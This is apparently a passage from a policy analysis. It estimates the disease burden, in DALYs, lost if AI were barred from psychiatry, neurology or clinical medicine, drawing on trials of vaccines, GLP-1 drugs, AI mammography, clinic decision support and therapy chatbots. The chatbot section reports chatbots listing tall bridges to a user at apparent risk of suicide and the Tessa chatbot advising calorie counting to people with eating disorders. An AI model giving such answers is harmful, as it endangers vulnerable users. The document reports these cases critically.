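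No other brain disease has a preventable burden nearly this large. Lead exposure accounts for 63.1% of the burden of intellectual disability without another known cause, but the total burden of that condition is only 3.8 million DALYs. High blood sugar accounts for 14.6% of the dementia burden (interval 1.2% to 29.4%), or about 6 million DALYs. The researchers assessed only three risks for dementia and left out hearing loss, so the full preventable share may be larger.

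In practice, prevention achieves much less than these fractions. No health service can give everyone ideal blood pressure. If half of the 300 people in the town were given treatment and half of those took it, it would prevent at most 1.5 of the 16 strokes, or 9%. The effects of past exposure also last, so a smoker who quits today remains at some extra risk for years. The calculation also assumes that the risk factor causes the disease.

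Prevention can bring less benefit than expected. *Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass for Cooking and Effects on Birth Weight* (Clasen and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of about 3,200 pregnant women in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda, half of whom received gas stoves and free fuel. These women's exposure to fine particles was about two-thirds lower than the comparison group's, but their babies were not significantly heavier. Smoke may do its harm earlier, or through other illnesses, or the effects attributed to it in earlier studies may have been caused by poverty.

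Some neurological diseases have declined sharply without any advance in brain science. The age-adjusted burden of tetanus, which attacks the nerves, has fallen by 93% since 1990, mainly because of vaccination. The burden of neural tube defects, in which a baby's spine or brain does not form properly, has fallen by 48%, partly because some countries add folic acid to flour.

### Shingles vaccination and dementia

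Attributable fractions cover only known causes. The chickenpox virus, which stays dormant in nerve cells and can return decades later as shingles, may be a cause of dementia that is not yet included. People who choose to get a shingles vaccine develop dementia less often, but they may also be more careful about their health in general.

The Welsh health service accidentally created a better comparison when it introduced the vaccine in 2013. People born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, while anyone born earlier was never eligible. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* compares people born just before and just after that date, who should differ in almost nothing else. Only 0.01% of those born a week too early to be eligible got the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later.

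Fewer than half of the eligible people had the vaccine, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the two groups to estimate the effect of vaccination itself. A gap of one percentage point at the cut-off would imply an effect of about two points in those vaccinated. They estimated that vaccination reduced the chance of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, or a fifth. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 7.1 points, so the true benefit could be small. *Off-Target Effects of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*, a review of later research, notes that the effect was stronger in women.

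Australia made a similar change in November 2016, when people aged 70 to 79 became eligible for free vaccination. *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* used records from 65 general practices to compare people who turned 80 just before the start date with those who turned 80 just after. The researchers again found signs that the vaccine protected against dementia. In *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages*, they returned to the Welsh data and found fewer diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, and fewer deaths from dementia among patients who already had it.

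This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but the results apply only to people around 80 and to an older, live vaccine. They also rely on diagnoses in medical records, and doctors miss many cases of dementia. Nobody knows whether the vaccine works by suppressing the virus or by stimulating the immune system more generally, and it may delay dementia rather than prevent it. Removing a fifth of the world's dementia burden would prevent the loss of about 8 million DALYs a year, but vaccination would achieve less than that because many people develop dementia before 80.

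An AI system could design such a vaccine under the middle exclusion, because the work concerns viruses and immune cells, but it could not look for the vaccine's effect on dementia. Human researchers would have to think to look for that effect themselves, as they did in Wales.

### Weight-loss drugs, drinking and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Companies developed such drugs for diabetes and obesity. Singh and Das (2026) recount in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* that patients then began to report losing interest in alcohol.

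Researchers in Copenhagen tested weekly semaglutide in 108 people with both obesity and alcohol use disorder. Everyone received cognitive behavioural therapy along with either semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, according to NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026). MIMS's *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals with alcohol use disorder, obesity* reports that the share of days with heavy drinking fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo, and that the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the difference at 13.7 points. Doctors would need to treat about four people with semaglutide for one more to benefit, compared with at least seven for the drugs approved for alcohol use disorder.

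That is a large effect for an addiction drug, but a fifth of the participants did not complete the treatment, and AJMC (2026) points out that the researchers collected no data after it ended. The placebo group improved nearly two-thirds as much as the semaglutide group. Some of that improvement probably came from the talking treatment, which the restriction would stop AI from improving.

Other trials have given mixed results. Exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, did not reduce heavy drinking overall. In a 2025 trial, people on semaglutide had fewer drinks on the days they drank but drank on just as many days. In a trial of semaglutide tablets, heavy drinking days did fall, but the tablets did not reduce craving in response to alcohol cues in a laboratory, which was the trial's main goal. Singh and Das note that no randomised trial has yet shown lasting abstinence or fewer deaths. The drugs may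 act on the brain's reward system, or they may make people too full or nauseous to drink much.

The results in Alzheimer's disease are worse. Patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes had developed dementia less often than other patients, and animal studies looked promising. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports two trials in 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's disease. After two years, patients in the first trial had declined by an average of 2.3 points on either semaglutide or placebo, and those in the second had declined by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo. The largest benefit within either trial's confidence interval was 0.35 points. Lecanemab's disputed benefit was 0.45 points on the same scale, so these trials were large enough to rule out even an effect of that size.

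One explanation is that the drug barely reached the brain. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* cites a measurement showing that the concentration of semaglutide in patients' spinal fluid was less than 0.1% of that in their blood. Another is that treatment came too late. Stina Börchers, who led a recent review of the evidence, told Newsweek that any benefit may depend on starting before much damage has occurred (Gray, 2026, *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health*). She considers people with obesity or type 2 diabetes the most plausible candidates.

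A trial of dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, in 9,901 people with diabetes gives this a little support. *Recent advances in incretin-based therapy for the treatment of cognitive impairment* reports that cognitive impairment occurred at 4.05 per 100 patient-years with the drug and 4.35 with placebo, a difference of 7%. The researchers got a reduction of 14% only after an adjustment they had not planned in advance. *Impact of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists on Cognitive Performance in Adults at Risk*, which pooled randomised trials in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, found no difference in overall cognition.

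Research on the body sometimes produces treatments for the mind, but not reliably. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* concludes that patient records and a plausible mechanism are not enough to predict that a drug will help people who already have symptoms. An estimate of the health benefit lost to the restriction should include some allowance for lucky discoveries, but only a modest one for psychiatry.

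### Bodily diseases that depend on behaviour

Behaviour also causes much of the burden that GBD researchers assign to the heart, lungs and other organs. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* attributes 1.27 billion of the world's 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 (45.5%) to risks that people could in principle change. Behavioural risks account for 808 million DALYs (28.9%), metabolic risks such as high blood pressure for 507 million (18.1%), and environmental and occupational risks for 445 million (16.0%). These groups overlap, and behavioural risks with no metabolic or environmental risk involved account for 475 million DALYs (17%).

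The behavioural figure overstates the role of habits, because it includes low birthweight and poor growth in childhood, which are remedied mostly by food and medical care rather than by changing habits. Smoking accounts for 5.8% of all DALYs, alcohol for 2.0%, unsafe sex for 1.8% and drug use for 1.1%. The four largest dietary risks are too little fruit (1.7%), too much salt (1.4%), too few whole grains (1.1%) and too few vegetables (0.8%).

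Most of these risks have some remedies that require knowledge of psychology and others that don't.

| Risk factor | Share of all DALYs | Remedies that need little psychology | Remedies that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 8.4% | Longer-lasting drugs | Helping patients to keep taking them |
| Fine-particle pollution | 8.2% | Cleaner fuels, filters | Persuading families to cook differently |
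| Smoking | 5.8% | Treatments for lung disease and cancer | Help with quitting |
| High blood sugar | 5.8% | Better diabetes drugs | Changing diet and exercise |
| High body mass index | 4.9% | Weight-loss drugs | Changing eating habits |
| Alcohol | 2.0% | Treatments for liver disease | Counselling |
| Unsafe sex | 1.8% | Vaccines, HIV drugs | Encouraging condom use |

Doctors spent decades advising patients with obesity to eat less, with poor results, and now have drugs that reduce hunger. An AI system could improve these drugs by studying hormones and receptors. But the drugs work partly by changing what people want, so a strict regulator might object to them even though obesity is not a psychiatric condition.

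Smoking is harder to separate from psychology. Anthenelli and colleagues (2016), in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch*, gave about 8,000 smokers one of these treatments or a placebo, plus brief counselling. From week 9 to week 24, 21.8% of those on varenicline, the most effective drug, did not smoke, compared with 9.4% on placebo. Varenicline acts on nicotine receptors in the brain, so an AI system could not work on a successor if the restriction covered addiction. It could still work on treatments for the cancers and heart attacks that smoking causes, but not on drugs that help prevent them by helping people quit.

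### Medicines that patients do not take

Even when a good drug exists, many patients stop taking it. The World Health Organization's *Adherence to Long-Term Therapies* (2003) estimated that about half of patients with chronic illnesses in rich countries take their treatment as prescribed, and that a smaller share do in poor countries. Some patients forget, while others dislike the side effects, can't afford the pills or see no reason to treat an illness they can't feel, such as high blood pressure.

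In a simple model, a drug's benefit is its effect when taken multiplied by the share of patients who take it. If a drug prevents 30% of strokes in people who take it, and half of patients do, it prevents 15% of strokes across all patients. Raising the share to 65% would increase this to 19.5%. Chemists could get the same result without changing anyone's behaviour by making a drug that prevents 39% of strokes in people who take it.

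It is not clear that better knowledge of psychology would raise adherence by that much. In *Interventions for enhancing medication adherence*, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2014) reviewed 182 randomised trials of ways to get patients to take their medicines. Many of the trials used education or counselling. Only 5 of the 17 most reliable trials improved both adherence and patients' health. An AI system that talked to each patient every day might do better, but these results are a reason for caution.

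Simpler treatment can help without any model of the patient. Thom and colleagues (2013) combined several heart drugs in one pill and tested it in about 2,000 people with heart disease or a high risk of it. After about 15 months, 86% of the people given the combined pill were taking their medicines, against 65% of those with separate prescriptions. Blood pressure and cholesterol improved only slightly, partly because many participants were already taking their medicines before the trial. Doctors inject inclisiran, which roughly halves LDL cholesterol, twice a year after the first two doses, so patients have no daily pill to forget. AI could design more drugs like this under the narrow or middle exclusion.

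### A rough estimate of the two effects

No study measures how much burden crosses the line in either direction, so the ranges below are judgements. For stroke, the upper figure is the attributable fraction, and the lower figure assumes that prevention removes a little under half of that. For the rest of neurology, the evidence on blood sugar and shingles vaccination would justify about a tenth, and the range runs from half to twice that. For psychiatry, the only trial evidence above concerns alcohol, so the range mostly allows for unexpected future findings.

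| Excluded field | DALYs (millions) | Share still reachable | DALYs still reachable (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 157 | 40–84% | 63–132 |
| Other neurology | up to 134 | 5–20% | 7–27 |
| Mental disorders, addiction and self-harm | 238 | 5–15% | 12–36 |
| Total | up to 530 | 15–37% | 82–195 |

Stroke makes up most of the total. Without stroke, AI could still reach only 5% to 17% of the burden that the middle exclusion covers.

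In the other direction, the middle exclusion leaves about 2.27 billion DALYs open to AI. Smoking, alcohol, drugs, unsafe sex and the four dietary risks together account for at most 15.7% of all DALYs, or 440 million. Removing overlaps, and the stroke and addiction burden that the exclusion already covers, might leave 12% to 15% of the permitted burden. If drugs and other permitted remedies could deliver between half and three-quarters of the possible improvement, 3% to 7.5% of the permitted burden would remain out of reach. Medicines that patients don't take might add about two percentage points, bringing the total to 5% to 10%, or roughly 110 to 230 million DALYs.

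The two corrections therefore roughly cancel under the middle exclusion, so the plain burden share of 18% or 19% is a reasonable starting point there, but not under the narrow exclusion, where stroke is already open to AI and only 12 to 36 million of the excluded DALYs remain reachable. If the regulator defines psychiatry by diagnosis, AI could still help people eat better and take their pills, and little of the permitted burden would be out of reach. If the rule bars AI from anything that requires a model of human behaviour, it could put 130 to 260 million DALYs of bodily disease out of reach, which might be more than the whole burden of mental disorders.

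## What excluding clinical medicine would cost

A ban on AI in psychiatry or neurology would leave work on other diseases mostly untouched, but a ban in clinical medicine would affect every disease, because all treatments pass through it. A cancer drug that AI designs helps nobody until someone has tested it in people and a doctor has prescribed it. In the United States, treatments that went through trials and clinics produced about half of the recent gain in life expectancy. A ban would lose less health benefit than that figure suggests if people can do the same clinical work without AI. They could probably run the trials, though more slowly, but many countries have too few doctors and therapists to provide the care.

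Suppose laboratories produce 20 promising drugs a year, human-run trials can test 25, and AI raises the laboratories' output to 100. If AI also doubles trial capacity, companies can test 50 drugs a year, 30 more than before. If AI is banned from trials, they can test 25, only 5 more than before. The ban would remove five-sixths of the gain, even though laboratories could still use AI. But if laboratories still produced 20 drugs a year and AI made each one twice as likely to work, human staff could test them all, and no benefit would be lost at this stage. The loss therefore depends on whether AI brings more drugs or better ones, and so far it has mainly made drugs quicker to design.

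### Three versions of the ban

The broad exclusion combines three prohibitions that a regulator could impose separately.

A data ban would keep patient data from AI. People would run the trials and use AI only in the laboratory. They could still give it summary results, such as the average fall in blood pressure, which reveal almost nothing about how patients think. But AI could not look for patterns that nobody had thought to summarise, such as the loss of interest in alcohol among people taking weight-loss drugs. It also could not link patients' genes to their diagnoses, which would make some of its laboratory work worse. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs supported by such genetic links were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials and reach the market as drugs without them.

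A trial ban would stop AI from helping to design or analyse trials, which companies already use it to do. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a large drug company that relies on the AI model Claude to predict whether expensive trials will succeed. A good prediction could spare patients a pointless trial and free trial places for a better drug.

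A care ban would stop AI from diagnosing patients, advising doctors or talking to people who are ill. It would forfeit benefits that don't depend on new discoveries, because AI could help deliver existing treatments.

Within each version, some systems need to model people more than others. A chatbot that treats depression has to predict how a person will feel on reading its next sentence, but a program that looks for tumours in X-rays doesn't need to model patients' minds.

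### Where past gains in health came from

The British physician Thomas McKeown argued that medicine contributed little to longer lives, because deaths from tuberculosis and other infections had fallen far before doctors had effective drugs against them. *Health system outcomes and determinants amenable to public health in industrialized countries* lists Mackenbach and Bunker among the researchers who replied that medical care deserved a reasonable share of the credit. How much it deserves depends partly on the period. According to *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950*, better housing, diet, water and food were fundamental to the fall in infectious deaths in rich countries between 1880 and 1950. After 1950, most countries focused on medical treatment and vaccines.

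US life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. In *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*, Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020) estimated how many years each cause of death had added or removed by starting with 1990 death rates and changing one cause at a time to its 2015 rate. Twelve causes each made a difference of at least 0.1 years, and together they explained 2.9 of the 3.3 years. The researchers then divided the change for each cause between public health, drugs and other medical care, using published models where they could and their own calculations or doctors' opinions otherwise.

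| Cause of death | Years of life expectancy gained | Public health | Drugs | Other medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1.76 | 39% | 52% | 7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.34 | 81% | 5% | 11% |
| Stroke | 0.33 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| Infant deaths | 0.28 | 39% | 21% | 20% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.24 | – | 76% | 24% |
| Road accidents | 0.19 | 90% | – | 10% |
| Breast cancer | 0.13 | – | 60% | 31% |
| Poisoning and overdose | −0.32 | 4% | 96% | – |

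Across all twelve causes, public health accounted for 44% of the 3.3-year gain, drugs for 35% and other care, such as surgery and screening, for 13%. Unexplained changes subtracted 7%, mostly through a rise in recorded deaths from dementia, which may have happened only because doctors now fill in death certificates differently.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The HIV figures come from a survey of sixteen physicians. The overall ranking depends on counting opioid deaths as harm from drugs. When Buxbaum and colleagues counted them as a failure of public health instead, the two shares swapped, to 44% for drugs and 35% for public health. The method also assumes that causes of death are independent, although a person saved from a heart attack may be unusually likely to have a stroke. All four researchers had grant support from the American drug industry's trade association, though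 their main result puts public health first.

A more serious problem for estimating the health benefit lost to the restriction is that life expectancy reflects only deaths, so better treatment for depression would hardly change these figures. The study therefore provides little information about psychiatry, but it is useful for the rest of medicine.

Drugs and other medical care produced 48% of the gain, or 57% with opioid deaths moved. Someone had to test these treatments on patients, and doctors had to provide them. The broad exclusion would also have kept AI from contributing to some of the public health share. For example, campaigns against letting babies sleep on their stomachs produced much of the fall in sudden infant deaths. That fall made up 39% of the improvement in infant mortality and added about 0.11 years to life expectancy. Researchers had found the danger by comparing babies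 who died with babies who did not, and an AI system barred from clinical records could not have made that comparison. It could still have helped to design safer cars, because that work falls outside clinical medicine.

Much of the gain also came from wider use of existing knowledge. People knew well before 1990 that smoking was dangerous and that seat belts protected them, and statins, the main cholesterol drugs, became available in the late 1980s. Past discoveries took decades to deliver much of their benefit, so an AI ban that covers the delivery of care could sacrifice a great deal of health benefit even if laboratory research continued at full speed.

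### Deaths from poor care and missing care

We can estimate what better delivery could achieve by counting the deaths that existing medicine could have prevented. Buxbaum and colleagues cite a review by Kaplan and Milstein that attributed 5% to 15% of premature deaths to a lack of modern medical care, and most of the others to behaviour and social circumstances. Medicine's share of past gains is much larger, which is compatible with that range because the range covers deaths that still happen in a country where most people with high cholesterol or an infection can already get treatment.

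The figures for poorer countries are much higher. In *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, Kruk and colleagues (2018) compared death rates in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. They estimated that good care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths in 2016. Of these deaths, 5.0 million were among people who had received poor care and 3.6 million were among people who had not used care.

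Worldwide, the average death in 2023 meant about 30 years of life lost, since roughly 60 million deaths accounted for 1.81 billion YLL. At that rate, 8.6 million deaths would equal about 260 million DALYs, or 9% of the global burden of disease, which is more than mental disorders cause. Some of the deaths attributed to poor care may have been avoidable only if the patients had come sooner. Even so, poor care is clearly a very large cause of lost health, and it kills people who have already reached a clinic.

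Diagnostic errors harm patients in rich countries too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that they kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of these harms, so a system that reminded doctors of the right disease at the right moment could in principle prevent many of them, but trials are needed to establish whether AI does this in practice.

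### AI in cancer screening

The best results so far come from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a system in which AI scored each woman's images for risk, sent them to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

In a mammography trial, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. A higher detection rate can mislead, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings because radiologists missed them or they weren't yet visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson,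 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI was not much worse and may have been better. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening reduces them. But the time it saves radiologists is still valuable because, according to Lund University, breast radiologists are in short supply. AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy trials. In one trial with 685 patients, doctors using AI found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

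The care ban would forbid all this, even though a program can read mammograms without a model of humans. Screening is therefore the clearest case in which banning AI from clinical medicine would sacrifice health without reducing the knowledge of minds in AI systems.

### AI advice in primary care

AI has been less successful in ordinary consultations, where a health worker has to make sense of an open-ended complaint. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gives its staff an AI system that checks their notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found fewer errors among staff who had the system, but the researchers did not assign the system at random.

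*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at the same company. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the AI. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

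The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the odds of failure were 23% lower after adjustment for the clinic and the officer. The result probably reversed because patients were unevenly spread between the groups. One busy clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the comparison group. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so it is unclear whether the AI helped. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

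Even a modest benefit could be worth having. The central estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and running the model cost four cents per patient, so each failure prevented would cost $8. According to Epocrates, confirming such an effect in a similar setting would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients. Most of Penda's patients are fairly young people with infections, and 98% recovered without a treatment failure anyway. That left little room for improvement, so sicker patients might benefit more.

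Expert reviewers did judge that health workers in the AI group wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such ratings. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patients, read an AI system's comments on it, and revised it. A physician on site examined the same patients separately and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

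The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and liked the advice. Academic doctors who saw only the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections showed no clear gain either. The notes may have become more complete without describing the patients any better. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plans closer to the physician's.

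Both trials took place between January and July 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable. Better models should give better advice, but staff still have to use it well. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In Kenya, staff fully followed the AI's most serious warnings in only 195 of 1,000 cases that experts reviewed, even though the experts considered 92% of those warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate.

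Reliance on AI can also do harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of AI in African clinics, found that staff took up harmful and helpful advice unevenly. In a colonoscopy study, doctors used to working with AI found growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. That study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may explain the drop. If reliance on AI did cause it, a ban on AI in care would forfeit less benefit, but a ban imposed after doctors have come to depend on AI would do more harm than one imposed at the start.

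### Chatbots for depression and anxiety

Talk therapy is the hardest kind of care to separate from a human model. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built for this purpose. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list.

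Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points for those using the Therabot chatbot and by 2.6 for those on a waiting list. Four weeks after treatment ended, scores were down 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety also improved more with the chatbot. Participants used it for over six hours on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

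The difference for depression was between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations. This isn't comparable with the advantage of a typical antidepressant over a placebo, which is a little over a third as large, because Therabot was tested against a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so they lack the hope and attention that a placebo provides. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong, which would be expensive with millions of users. A fairer test would compare Therabot with a human therapist, or with a friendly chatbot that offered no therapy.

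Trials of general-purpose chatbots are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Some chatbots have also given bad answers. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) told chatbots that a user had just lost a job and wanted to know which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some of the chatbots listed bridges. In 2023 an American eating disorder charity withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it had advised them to count calories and lose weight. An earlier version with pre-written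 replies had reduced concerns about weight and shape in a randomised trial, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI. Good results for one version of a chatbot may therefore not hold for the next.

Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that know which words lift a person's mood applies to therapy chatbots more than to anything else in medicine. A chatbot that makes a suicidal person feel worse draws on the same knowledge as one that comforts them. Therapy chatbots belong to psychiatry, so the narrow exclusion already forbids them, and any estimate of the broad exclusion should not count their benefits again.

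### Delivering treatments that already exist

Therapy chatbots could matter a great deal because so few people with mental illness get good treatment. *Investing in the future*, by Herbig, Coe and colleagues for the McKinsey Health Institute, estimates that wider use of proven treatments could avert 150 million DALYs in 2050. That is 41% of the 365 million DALYs it projects mental and substance use disorders will cause that year on present trends.

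The 365 million is larger than GBD's count partly because it includes physical illness that mental disorders make more likely. In 2025, that illness accounted for 107 million of the 290 million DALYs. The 150 million estimate assumes that 90% of the people affected would get the treatment they need, roughly ten times the share of people with major depression who got even minimally adequate treatment in 2021. The institute estimates that this coverage would have cost about $350 billion in 2025, while governments on average spend about 2% of their health budgets on mental health. The 150 million is therefore best read as the most that existing treatments could achieve with unlimited funding.

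None of these treatments needs AI to discover it. Doctors have used psychotherapy and psychiatric drugs for decades, and these account for nearly 80 million of the 150 million DALYs. Herbig and colleagues mention digital therapy only in passing, as an emerging option.

AI could still help by providing therapy where there are no therapists. Giving each of the 236 million people with major depression twelve hour-long sessions a year would take 2.8 billion hours, or 2.8 million full-time therapists each seeing patients for 1,000 hours a year. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health Atlas 2020* gives a median of 13 mental health workers of every kind per 100,000 people, or about a million worldwide if that rate applied everywhere. These workers already have other patients, including people with schizophrenia, who often need much more care.

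Governments could also train people who are not therapists, which doesn't require software that understands people. In a trial of 573 adults in Zimbabwe, Chibanda and colleagues (2016) tested the Friendship Bench, in which lay health workers, many of them older women, sit with patients on benches outside clinics and teach them to work through their problems. Six months later, 14% of those who had used the benches had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those who had received usual care with some extra education. That is a better result than any chatbot has produced.

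How many of the 150 million DALYs could be averted only with AI therefore depends on what governments would do without it. If they paid for enough human care, AI would save money but add little health. If spending stays near its present level, human services might avert 50 million DALYs in 2050 and cheap AI therapy another 50 million, so a third of the 150 million would depend on AI. These numbers are illustrative, because no trial has yet shown that AI therapy works for years at a time or in poor countries with little supervision. But if they are roughly right, the restriction could result in tens of millions more DALYs a year in psychiatry alone, even if it delayed no discoveries.

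### Whether people can take over at the clinic door

A supporter of the restriction might answer that AI can do the laboratory work and hand the results to human staff. That argument is more convincing for trials than for care.

For trials, the main loss would be time. The drugs that DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen studied took, on average, about 31 months to go from first synthesis to a first test in people, and another 97 months to reach approval. If AI cut the laboratory stage to nothing and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 128 months to 97, or by about a quarter.

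Even without the ban, AI could not remove all of the other 97 months. A company that wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years has to wait three years. The ban would therefore lose only the time that AI could have saved, such as time spent finding patients, opening hospital sites, and checking and analysing data. These savings may be large. Patients in the trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, will receive treatment for one year, while an average Phase III trial lasts nearly four years.

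Difficulty finding patients often delays trials. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports an Anthropic executive's claim that slow enrolment delays as many as 80% of trials. Anthropic was announcing a deal to supply its AI model, Claude, to ICON, which runs trials for drug companies, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. The figure also doesn't measure how long the delays last. An AI system could search hospital records for eligible patients, but both the data ban and the trial ban would rule this out.

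If AI could save 30 of the 97 months, a ban on using it in trials would delay each new drug by two and a half years, and patients would lose 12.5% of the drug's benefit over its first twenty years. That loss is real, but much smaller than one might expect from medicine's 48% share of past gains in life expectancy.

The loss would be larger if drugs also had to wait for trials. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the delays move to later stages, such as experiments and checking. They surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited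 these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also covered science in general, so it is only indirect evidence about trials.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same pattern in medicine: AI speeds up a field only as far as researchers can test its ideas quickly. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a biologist has to build a predicted protein and try it in a living system. Testing in medicine is slower still, because the final test requires patients and often takes years. If AI produced five times as many plausible drugs, human-run trials would probably limit progress within a few years.

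Human staff could shorten the queue without AI. Many psychiatric and neurological trials are too small to detect a modest benefit, so better planning would produce more knowledge from the same patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the RECOVERY trial enrolled patients across Britain's hospitals using a short form and simple rules. Within about a hundred days, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients from 25.7% to 22.9%. The trial had unusual advantages because hospitals were full of people with the same new disease and the outcome was clear after 28 days. A trial in early Alzheimer's disease could not be that fast, but most trials could be simpler than they are.

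Human staff are much less able to replace AI in care. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Doctors cannot take over from AI in clinics that have none, and training enough of them would take decades. The places where a care ban would be hardest to work around are also those where poor and missing care does the most damage. However, the trials have not yet shown that AI advice makes patients in these places healthier, so the largest potential benefit at risk from a care ban is also the least certain.

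A regulator could avoid part of the loss by restricting what AI may learn rather than where it may be used. Programs that read mammograms, retinal photographs or blood tests could remain legal, as could programs that analyse laboratory measurements from trials with the doctors' notes removed. Chatbots would stay banned, and AI would still have no access to free-text records. This would keep the best-proven uses of AI in clinics, and the remaining loss would fall mainly on psychiatry and on patients in poor countries who have nobody else to consult.

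## A worked estimate of the share forgone

The health benefit lost by restricting AI depends on three things in each field of medicine: how much disease there is, how much of it AI could help remove, and how much of that help would remain under the restriction. Researchers have measured only the first. Under plausible assumptions about the other two, barring AI from psychiatry and neurology would lose between 9% and 24% of the benefit. Barring it from clinical medicine as well would lose 41% if the rest of medicine kept 70% of its benefit, and 58% if it kept half.

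### The formula

Share forgone = 1 − (Σ *b* · *r* · *k*) / (Σ *b* · *r*)

To apply Σ, work out the product for each field and add up the results.

The letter *b* is a field's share of the world's DALYs. GBD researchers measure this, though they fill many gaps in their data with models. The letter *r* is the fraction of the field's burden that an unrestricted AI would help avert, beyond what people would avert without it. We have to assume a value for *r*, because nobody can measure it yet and the record of drug development gives only hints. The letter *k* is the retained fraction. It is also an assumption, but evidence on prevention and clinical trials narrows it a little.

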